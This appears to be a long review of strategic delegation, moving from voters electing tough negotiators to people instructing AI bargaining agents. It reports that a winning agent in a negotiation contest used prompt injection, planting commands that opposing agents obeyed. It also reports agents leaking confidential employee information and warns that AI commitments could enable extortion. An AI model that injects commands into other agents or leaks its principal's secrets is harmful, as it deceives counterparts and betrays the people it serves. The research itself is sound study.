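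Suppose the median voter wants policy at 5, the lenders want it at 7 and each side has half the influence. The median voter would like a government at 3, which would bring policy to 5. In the standard citizen-candidate model, where the winner has full control, two candidates could both stand very close to her position if campaigning cost almost nothing. This can't happen with the lenders involved. A rival at 4 would bring policy to 5.5, but he would rather have it at 5, so he would prefer to lose to the candidate at 3 and has no reason to stand.

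A contest between two candidates is possible only if they are further apart. If people's dissatisfaction is proportional to their distance from the policy, the candidates in this example must be at least 4 units apart, such as at about 1 and 5. Policy then ends up at about 4 or 6, so neither candidate's victory gives the median voter a policy of 5.

Someone at 1 could also run unopposed and bring policy to 4. The median voter would rather elect the person at 3, who would win if he ran. But he prefers policy at 4 to the policy at 5 that his own election would bring, so he doesn't run against the extreme candidate. The country ends up with a leader more extreme than its median voter would choose even for strategic reasons, so researchers can't use the distance between voters and their representatives to measure how strategically the voters behaved.

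Aytimur and colleagues apply the argument to Greece, where the left-wing party Syriza won the January 2015 election while the EU and the International Monetary Fund were pressing the country to accept austerity. Voters may have wanted a government that would resist its lenders, but they may also have been angry with the two parties that had dominated Greek politics for three decades. The model's result also applies only to contests between two candidates, since three or more can take similar positions.

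### Tests that would identify a strategic choice

The clearest test is to ask the same person to choose who should fill two offices, one that sets policy alone and one that has to bargain. Strategic delegation predicts that she will choose different people for the two offices. A general liking for tough leaders should affect both choices equally, since her own views stay the same. If researchers also invent the candidates, primaries and the supply of moderates can't affect whom she has to choose from.

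A difference between a voter's views and her representative's could still have a cause other than strategic choice. She may think a hardliner is a more skilful negotiator, or expect power-sharing to dilute his policies. Changing what the other side can see helps to separate these motives.

| Reason for preferring a tougher representative | Does it depend on the office having to bargain? | Does it depend on the other side seeing his goals? |
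|---|---|---|
| Strategic delegation | Yes | Yes |
| Compensational voting | Yes | No |
| Belief that he negotiates more skilfully | Yes | No |
| Fear, or a liking for tough leaders | No | No |
| Agreement with him on more issues | No | No |

Researchers can also vary the voting rule or the division of costs. A strategic voter should want a more reluctant delegate when decisions require unanimity than when they require only a small majority, as in Harstad's model. She should also want a delegate who favors more spending when other districts share the cost. If she wants the same person under all these arrangements, she is probably not choosing that person for a bargaining advantage.

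The model may also predict a shift towards the centre, as Gibbs and Judd's does. Researchers therefore need to specify the bargaining rules and the expected direction in advance, because otherwise they could interpret almost any difference as strategy.

Asking voters what they expect the other side to do under each candidate provides better evidence than asking for their reasons, because people can invent a strategic explanation for a choice they made out of anger. A voter who expects a foreign government to offer the same terms whichever candidate wins has no strategic reason to choose the hawk. But Schelling recognised that people can use bargaining tactics by intuition, so a voter who can't explain her choice may still have made it strategically.

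### How close existing studies come

Among field studies, the Finnish mergers come closest to changing only the bargaining, because the same places moved from separate budgets to a shared one. However, the data don't show how much the candidates wanted to spend. Kedar's four-country comparison measures the difference between voters and parties, but it tests compensational voting, which doesn't require other parties to respond.

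The climate experiment comes closer to the theory in one respect, since players elected negotiators who faced other groups with money at stake. But the same players did not also elect someone to make decisions alone, without negotiating, so a preference for selfish representatives could reflect ordinary selfishness. The survey experiments on hawks and doves tested how people react to a leader's policy, not whom they would send to negotiate.

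Ahler and Broockman's experiment could be adapted to fill this gap. They measured people's own views two months before asking them to choose, which reduced the pressure to be consistent, and they assigned the politicians' positions at random. They did not vary the politicians' powers. A new version could tell some participants that the winner would set a town's budget alone, and others that the winner would negotiate it with a neighbouring town that paid half the cost. It could also vary whether the neighbours knew the winner's views.

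A voter who wants to spend 5 million on parks should choose a candidate who wants the same amount when the representative will decide alone. If she chooses a candidate who wants 8 million, but only when the representative must negotiate with neighbours who know his views, strategic delegation is the best explanation. If she chooses the 8 million candidate in every case, she probably wants more parks than she said or likes something else about him.

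## How people instruct AI negotiators, and what the instructions change

A buyer who has an AI system negotiate for her must tell it what she wants, so her instructions are a written record of the kind of delegate she chose. Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026).

People who ask for an agent tougher than themselves do not necessarily get better terms as a result. Köbis and colleagues found that machines usually followed instructions to cheat in a die-rolling task, but in a negotiation an agent that follows instructions may still fail, because the other side has to agree. Most research from 2025 and 2026 is about what the instructions achieve, with much less on why people choose them.

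### A contest between written instructions

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote prompts telling a language model how to negotiate. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to professionals. Their 451 agents all used the same model and negotiated with each other 180,098 times. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. They also negotiated a rental contract and a job offer, which each covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

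Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. One told an agent to lie about deadlines, make threats and never show weakness. But another told an agent that it was really a therapist whose goal was to make the other side feel understood.

These prompts show what entrants thought would win a prize, not how they would have bargained themselves. The contest also rewarded agents for leaving a good impression on the other side.

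### What warmth and dominance changed

Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both, as the therapist's did.

| Outcome | Warmer instructions | More dominant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | Fewer, on weaker evidence |
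| Value claimed in price negotiations | More | More |
| Joint value created when there were several issues | More | No clear change |
| Own points when talks on several issues ended in a deal | Fewer | More |

Warm agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. Estimates from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, imply that increasing a prompt's warmth from 0 to 100 raised the share of price negotiations that ended in a deal from about 55% to 73%. In negotiations over several issues, the warmest agents earned about 60 points less per deal than the coldest, out of about 1,800, but about 260 points more on average when failed negotiations were included.

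The benefit of dominance is less certain. Across all price negotiations, dominance had a clear effect on value claimed in the full data but not in the earlier analysis. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in results in the earlier analysis, so a prompt's tone predicted little about how any one negotiation would end.

Entrants chose their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may also have prepared their agents better in other ways. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to add warm or dominant wording at random to otherwise identical prompts. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

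A dominant manner is also different from the toughness in models of strategic delegation. The buyer's delegate paid 30 instead of 50 because he valued the good at only 60, and he could have been polite about it. An AI agent can likewise be warm in tone and still refuse to go above a low limit.

Some of the most successful prompts relied on other methods. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that the other agent then obeyed. It got its opponents to reveal what they might offer, then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse. It ranked in the bottom 4% of agents on its opponents' ratings of the experience. The best all-round agent worked through its goals, limits and likely concessions before negotiating, and hid this reasoning from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time.

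### An office market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and its language model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee's answers went into their agent's prompt, and the agents then traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

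One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted his colleagues to see him as nice, not as a haggler. A principal who will meet the other side the next day may therefore want a gentler agent than a principal who cares only about the price would.

In two of the four versions, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The table shows the estimated effects of aggressive instructions and of the stronger model. The median item sold for $12.

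| What changed | Estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: chance of selling an item | 5 percentage points higher | No |
| Aggressive seller: sale price, allowing for the asking price | About $1 higher | No |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | $0.56 higher | No |
| Stronger model for the seller: sale price | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Stronger model for the buyer: price paid | $2.45 lower | Yes |
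| Stronger model: deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item before adjusting for asking prices. Almost all of this difference came from the prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. Naming a higher price may have helped them, or they may have owned more valuable things.

The evidence that instructions made no difference is weaker than the evidence that the model mattered. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and there were few participants. The estimate for aggressive buyers is consistent with their paying anywhere from about $3 less to over $4 more. An aggressive prompt could therefore have saved a buyer as much as a stronger model did without the study detecting it.

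Participants did not seem to notice which model had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. People who can't tell how well their agent has done will find it hard to learn which instructions work.

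### Instructions that change the agent's goals

Telling an agent to act as though it loses little by waiting is closer to strategic delegation than telling it to sound tough. In Humphreys's example of dividing a dollar, the first proposer kept about 53 cents when each round of delay cost both sides 10%. If the first proposer instead used an agent that acted as though each round cost only 2%, that side would get about 85 cents in the same model, provided the other side believed the agent's cost was that low.

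Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this kind of instruction in 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand there was. The researchers wrote the prompts for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The patience they assigned to the agents accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the two sides divided the gains. The most profitable setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

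This is good evidence that an instruction can change the terms an agent gets, although the 90% partly reflects how widely the researchers varied patience compared with other factors. The agents also knew each other's assigned patience, so the commitment was visible. A firm that keeps its agent's instructions private can't count on the same result.

Patience also hurts the principal if they really lose by waiting. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. When waiting caused large losses, the delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gains. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did.

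These results qualify Anthropic's finding about stronger models, because a more capable agent does not always claim more for its principal. When Liang and Xu replaced a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding. But Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models.

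### How the other side responds

People may treat an AI negotiator differently if they know someone benefits from its earnings. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) studied this in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* with 78 participants in Osaka, 26 in each version of the experiment. Pairs had up to three rounds to divide 100 points. Some participants bargained with another person and the rest with GPT-5.4, which nearly always opened by offering them 40 points. Refusing could not earn them more, because a round of delay cut the responder's points to 40% of their value.

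| Opponent | Average opening offer by a human proposer | Unfair opening offers that human responders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI whose points went to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI whose points could go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People were more willing to accept unfair offers (those below 50) when the AI's points could go to a person, but they were no more generous on average when they made the offers themselves. An agent acting for a person may therefore be able to claim a little more before people refuse out of resentment.

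Another possible explanation is that some participants accepted unequal offers because they hoped to benefit from the AI's earnings themselves. Fu and colleagues did not tell them outright that another participant might receive the AI's points, because they wanted to avoid prompting generosity. They said only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. The AI's offers were also too moderate to show how people would respond to a very aggressive agent.

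Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built programs in the same trading game. The programs used Bayesian methods, updating their estimates as they saw new evidence. They made aggressive proposals that were often rejected, but they still earned the most. The language models made concessions that other language models usually accepted, and did about as well overall as people.

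A negotiator can do well even if its proposals are often rejected. A proposal that would earn 10 points and succeeds 30% of the time is worth 3 points on average, while one that would earn 2 and succeeds 90% of the time is worth 1.8. In the trading game, players could make other trades after a refusal, whereas an agent that failed to agree on the chair lost the whole sale. This difference may explain why aggressive proposals helped the Bayesian programs, while dominance had mixed results in the competition.

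Nobody instructed the language models to be tough, so the study does not show what such a prompt would achieve. But because the models conceded readily, people's instructions are harder to interpret. A user who tells an agent to bargain hard may only be trying to make it as firm as she is.

### Who uses a ready-made delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study when people hand over control. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They proposed trades in rotation over nine turns, and either of the other players could accept. The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate acted for the player without asking for approval. Players could decline the help on any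 turn, and the others couldn't see whether they had used it.

When the Delegate was available, 65% of players let it make at least one proposal, and it made just under half of all proposals. Players who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. For another game, 44% said they would choose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no help. Many who preferred the Advisor valued staying in control.

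In an earlier experiment, groups without AI averaged 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the most a group could earn. Access to the Delegate raised this average by about 0.08, but the gain was not statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The Advisor and the Coach brought no clear improvement.

In games with the Delegate, players who never used it for a proposal averaged 0.218 on the same scale, 21.6% more than the 0.179 averaged by players in the earlier experiment, who had no AI. Players who used the Delegate averaged 0.201. If the Delegate caused the gain among those who never used it, it did so by making better trades available to everyone, whereas a tough delegate would take more from the others. But the difference was not significant after correction either, and good bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves. Players who declined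 the Advisor saw no such gain, although its proposals led to about as many good trades. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that selection explains at least part of the result.

In the Advisor games, people could adjust the offers an agent suggested, but they sent 71% of them unchanged. When they changed an offer, they reduced the size of the trade 49% of the time and increased it 37% of the time. This suggests some caution, but a smaller trade is not necessarily tougher or softer.

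### Comparing people with their own agents

Results can vary a good deal with who writes the prompt. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that negotiated for them in an experimental market. The 2025 version of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* reports that outcomes varied more between these agents than between people negotiating directly. Imas and colleagues found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how their agents did, which Anthropic acknowledges is in some tension with its own result. One possible reason is that Anthropic's participants told an interviewer what they wanted instead of writing their own prompts, which may have evened out some of the differences.

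To find out whether people chose agents tougher than themselves, researchers need to know how each person would have bargained without an agent. A wider spread of outcomes is not enough to show it.

| Study | Who wrote the agent's instructions | Did the people it represented also bargain for themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Competition entrants | No |
| Anthropic | Employees, through an interview | No |
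| Zhu and colleagues | Researchers | Yes, on turns when they declined help |
| Liang and Xu | Researchers | It represented nobody |
| Fu and colleagues | Researchers | People bargained against it |

None of these five studies compares the instructions people give an agent with how those same people bargain for themselves. Zhu and colleagues recorded how people played, but those people could not tell the Delegate how to negotiate. Mell and colleagues came closer by comparing programming an agent with negotiating in person, but different people did each, and the study measured their attitudes to tactics instead of the terms they would accept.

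A better test would have the same person bargain both in person and through an agent. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay up to $10 for a lamp when she negotiates in person, and researchers then ask her to set her agent's limit. If she sets it at $7 when the seller can see it but at $10 when he can't, she is probably using the agent to commit herself to a lower price. If she sets it at $7 in both cases, she may just expect the agent to give in too easily.

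## Differences between electing a representative and configuring an AI negotiator

A buyer who would pay $10 for a lamp but sets her AI agent's limit at $7 is acting much like voters who elect a tough negotiator. But she can choose any limit, needs nobody else's vote and can change the limit in seconds. She can therefore more easily give the agent a goal unlike her own. That goal may also be less effective, because a seller has little reason to respect a limit that he can't see and she can easily raise.

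### Choosing any goal, alone and cheaply

Voters can elect only people who run, and in Aytimur and colleagues' model the candidate they want may not run. Someone configuring an AI agent can give it whatever goal would serve her best, which should make strategic delegation more common. If the agent's goals differ from hers, primaries or a shortage of candidates can't be the reason.

A user configuring an AI negotiator also decides alone. In most of the models this makes no difference, because the median voter already determines the result. But a real voter among 100,000 others almost never decides an election, so she has little reason to work out how a foreign government would respond to each candidate. A user has more reason to predict the other side's response, because she receives all the benefit or harm that results from her instructions.

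An AI negotiator is also easier to test than an elected leader. A user can simulate the same negotiation a thousand times with different limits, while a country may elect only five leaders in 20 years. But the simulations help her only if the simulated seller behaves like the real one. In the buyer and seller example, the best limit was exactly the seller's own, and a slightly lower one lost the sale. A user who trusts a poor simulation may lose more deals than one who hasn't tested her agent.

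Liang and Xu point out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not practically negotiate with one by one, which multiplies both the gains and the mistakes. Like Schelling's insurer, a firm that uses one agent with thousands of suppliers has a reputation to protect, so it has more reason to stand by the agent's limits than someone buying a single lamp.

### Misinforming one's own agent

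Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who use learning agents in repeated interactions, such as ad auctions. Each user tells her agent her costs or values, and the agents then play the same game many times. Each agent adjusts until no single fixed choice would have done noticeably better against what the others did. A user can often gain by misreporting her costs or values to her own agent.

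In one example, scaled up here from the original, two firms sell the same product. The price is $100 minus $1 for each unit the two firms produce in total, and each unit costs $50 to make.

| Cost that each firm tells its agent | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | $278 | $278 |
| $37.50 and $50 | 25 | 12.5 | $313 | $156 |
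| $40 and $40 | 20 | 20 | $200 | $200 |

Understating the cost has the same effect as an open sales bonus, and again both firms lose when both do it. But the bonus had to be visible, whereas firm 2's agent responds to firm 1's output and doesn't need to know what firm 1 told its agent. Repeated dealings can therefore substitute for visible instructions.

But firm 1 has to leave the false figure in place. Once firm 2 has cut its output to 12.5 units, firm 1 could earn $352 by producing 18.75. If it corrects the figure to do so, however, firm 2's agent will learn to expand again, and each firm's profit will return to $278.

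Misleading an agent does not always hurt both users. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in games similar to matching pennies, where one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, both users may misreport and get the same payoffs as if they had told the truth. In related work on repeated auctions, they found that users should tell their agents the truth when the winner pays her own bid, but can gain by misreporting when she pays the second-highest bid. This is the reverse of the textbook advice to people who bid for themselves.

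These agents follow fixed learning rules and don't try to work out what the other side wants. A language model might recognise an attempt to push it into cutting output and resist, as the human managers did in Huck and colleagues' experiment.

### Hidden limits and second thoughts

In a single negotiation with a stranger, the other side usually can't see an agent's instructions, which weakens their value as a commitment. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that bargain on people's behalf, treats revealing the principal's limit as a breach of confidentiality. That makes sense if the limit is the most a buyer would really pay, but a buyer who sets a lower one to influence the seller wants the seller to know it.

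Agents sometimes reveal private information anyway. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that divided up work tasks for employees and were told not to disclose personal information. Of the 135 agents that pursued one task, 41 revealed that their employee did not want to work with a certain colleague, usually to explain why they couldn't take a different task. They typically called this a hard constraint. A leak like this could reveal a tough limit, but a seller who hears about a hard constraint can't tell whether the agent is disclosing its instructions or bluffing.

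A user can also change her instructions much faster than voters can replace a leader. If the seller of the lamp holds out for $9, the buyer can still gain $1 by raising her agent's limit with one line of text. Delay protects some human delegates' contracts from renegotiation, but it does almost nothing to protect the limit she sets for her agent.

Being able to correct an agent is valuable for other reasons. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes an organisation's ability to revise the limits it sets on decisions as a stable premise of research on delegation. Anthropic let agents trade in its office market without human intervention, but said it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. An agent is safer if its user can easily correct it, but she is then less able to use it to commit herself.

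*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a way to give up some of this freedom. The parties write a contract with limits, such as a cap on the agent's spending. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action follows the contract, and a separate program blocks the action if the proof fails. Once the agent proves that it has met the goal, the system releases the money from escrow without anyone's approval. Such a contract could serve the same purpose as Schelling's enforceable bet if the seller can read it and the buyer has no other way to pay him.

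### When a person must approve the deal

Some agents need their user's approval to complete a deal. Whether this undermines a tough agent depends on which offers the user sees. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example uses an agent that acts as though the good were worth 60 instead of 100, and would therefore pay 30. If she can only veto deals the agent has accepted, the price is still 30, because the seller must satisfy the agent first. If the agent also forwards offers it would have refused, the seller can in effect bargain with her, and the price returns to 50.

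Under *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, an agent should ask its principal before exceeding its authority. An agent that does this will consult the buyer whenever the seller demands more than her limit, so the limit no longer commits her. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving users a period to veto their agent's actions. This would preserve the agent's toughness, because the user could block a bad deal but could not revive a good one the agent had turned down.

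A person who approves deals can also act as a ratifier. The buyer would be a poor one, since she would accept any price up to 100. But suppose an employee's agent values the good at 100, and the seller knows that the firm's finance director will reject any price above 40. The price then falls from 50 to 40. If the director loses little by repeatedly sending the agent back, he may get even better terms, as in Humphreys's model. The seller has to believe that the director exists and would refuse, so this works best when the seller trusts the agent not to make false claims.

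### What training can and can't limit

Training and a provider's rules may stop an agent from doing what its user asks, such as inventing a rival offer. But there is little evidence that these limits explain why tough instructions have weak effects. Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect in Anthropic's office market, yet Anthropic doubts that the agents were just bad at following instructions. When one participant asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy, it played the part enthusiastically. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, telling an agent how patient to be had a large effect.

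A rule against lying prevents the agent from deceiving the seller on its own initiative, but it doesn't prevent the user from deceiving her agent. If she falsely tells the agent that the lamp is worth only $7 to her, the agent can repeat this to the seller in good faith.

### Guarding information without changing goals

Developers can also train agents to protect a user's bargaining position without changing her goals. Models trained to be helpful may answer questions candidly even when the answer helps the other side, a weakness that *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses. In a rental negotiation, for example, GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints.

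They trained three small models on invented cases such as price negotiations, complaints and job applications. After each reply, another language model played the opponent and tried to work out the user's private information from what the agent had written. The trained model's reward was

U − 0.5L

where U measures progress on the user's task from 0 to 1, and L is the share of her sensitive information that the opponent could recover, with more damaging facts counting for more. A reply that fully served her but revealed half of this information would earn 0.75.

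Training cut leakage from 58% to 19% in one model and from 37% to 6% in another, and both also made more progress on the user's task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had leakage rates of 11% and 19% without this training. The trained models did not appear to have learned to lie instead. At most 3.1% of sampled replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

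An agent can guard information without having distorted goals. Suppose a seller who places no value on a good can make one final offer, and he thinks the buyer is equally likely to value it at 60 or 100. He asks for 60, because the buyer would always accept that, while asking for 100 would earn him only 50 on average. If the buyer really values the good at 100, an agent that keeps this secret saves her 40, since the seller would ask for 100 if he knew. That agent would still accept a price of 90, but an agent that acts as though the good were worth 60 would refuse it, and she would lose a gain of 10.

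A tough limit helps the buyer because the seller knows about it, whereas secrecy helps her by keeping him from learning the most she would pay. Better secrecy may also make people less likely to distort their agents' goals. A buyer who fears that her agent will reveal what the lamp is worth to her can protect herself by telling it a lower figure, but if she trusts it to keep the secret, she can tell it the truth.

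### Agents that can read each other's instructions

Technology could make instructions visible. *AI Identity* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which secure hardware proves cryptographically that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. In an experiment in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), some agents negotiating over an invention had a tool for checking such evidence about their own running environment.

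To convince a seller that her AI agent is tough, a buyer would have to prove which language model it uses and what prompt she gave it. The seller would also have to predict how that model would act on that prompt. Even a perfect proof of what is running now would not prevent the buyer from replacing the agent later.

Agents that can read each other's code can make their behaviour depend on it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only their own program.

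*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, both get 3. If only one player submits that program, it defects, and her opponent gets at most 2.

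But this is not the only equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes another, in which two programs ignore each other's code and always defect.

A test for identical programs is also fragile, since one extra space can end cooperation. It is hard to write a program that can analyze code different from its own. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the highest-ranked programs did not use it.

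Visible code can also make tough demands more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments could use them for extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If both do so before either can check what the other has done, they can't reach a deal.

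### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether principals could make such clashes less damaging without agreeing on who should back down. In their example, two countries discover oil in the desert between them, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army to claim the oil. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| This country's choice | The other country refrains | The other country claims the desert |
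|---|---|---|
| Claim the desert | 2 | −3 (war) |
| Refrain | 1 | 0 |

Neither parliament knows what the commissions will decide. But both could tell their commissions to send only the country's leader to claim the desert, without raising an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions would then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both claimed the desert, there would be no war, and each country would get 1 instead of −3.

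This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning every side does at least as well as it would have otherwise, whatever the delegates choose. For example, if each commission would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

As in other cases of strategic delegation, each country gives its delegate a goal different from its own, but here the distortion protects both countries. Each must make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion. The instructions therefore have to be visible and binding, which AI agents' prompts usually are not.

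The argument also assumes that delegates make the same choices whenever the payoffs have the same structure. A language model might not, because it may react to the idea of war as well as to the payoff assigned to it.

Principals might also demand more once a clash would do them less harm, or disagree about which improvement to adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans research on both problems. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds such improvements from programs that keep their original strategies but switch to an outcome better for both sides if those strategies clash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players commit to paying each other. In randomly generated games, this made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

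### Which mechanisms carry over

Whether others can see an agent's instructions matters less when software combines the requests of several agents. Suppose three people share an office, and the heating system averages the temperatures that their agents request. Two agents ask for 18 degrees, and the third person wants the office at 20. She can get this by telling her agent to ask for 24, which brings the average to 20. This works like compensational voting, and the others don't have to see her instructions or change their own requests.

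Shared budgets can create a similar incentive. If all departments share the cost of spending, and software divides the company's budget according to the value each department's agent reports for its spending, each manager gains by exaggerating that value. Only the software needs to receive the exaggerated figure.

The table applies this reasoning to each human mechanism. Its predictions are inferences from the models and experiments. Researchers could test them by varying what the other side sees and who can change the agent's instructions.

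| Mechanism | What it needs | Do AI negotiators meet the need today? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough delegate | A limit that the other side can see and the principal can't easily change | Rarely | Users set tougher limits when the other side can verify them than when they are secret |
| Ratification at home | An approver who is known to be harder to satisfy than the agent | Sometimes, especially within firms | A separate approver improves terms more than a user who approves her own deals |
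| Keen spenders on a shared budget | A system that acts on reported values and spreads the cost | Only where firms set up such a system | Users exaggerate what spending is worth to them, even when instructions are secret |
| Less green negotiators | Another side that does more when this side does less, and either visible goals or repeated dealings | In some repeated markets | Users understate what they care about more often in repeated dealings than in single ones |
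| Compensational voting | An outcome that averages several requests | Only where software combines requests | Users exaggerate more as their own share of the influence shrinks |
| Hawkish leaders | A visible readiness to break off talks, and concessions that both sides will honour | Rarely | When instructions are secret, aggressive agents cause more breakdowns without winning better terms |
| Moral distance | An agent that carries out instructions its user would be ashamed to carry out herself | Often, though it depends on the task and the model | Users accept harsher tactics through an agent, whether or not the other side can see the instructions |
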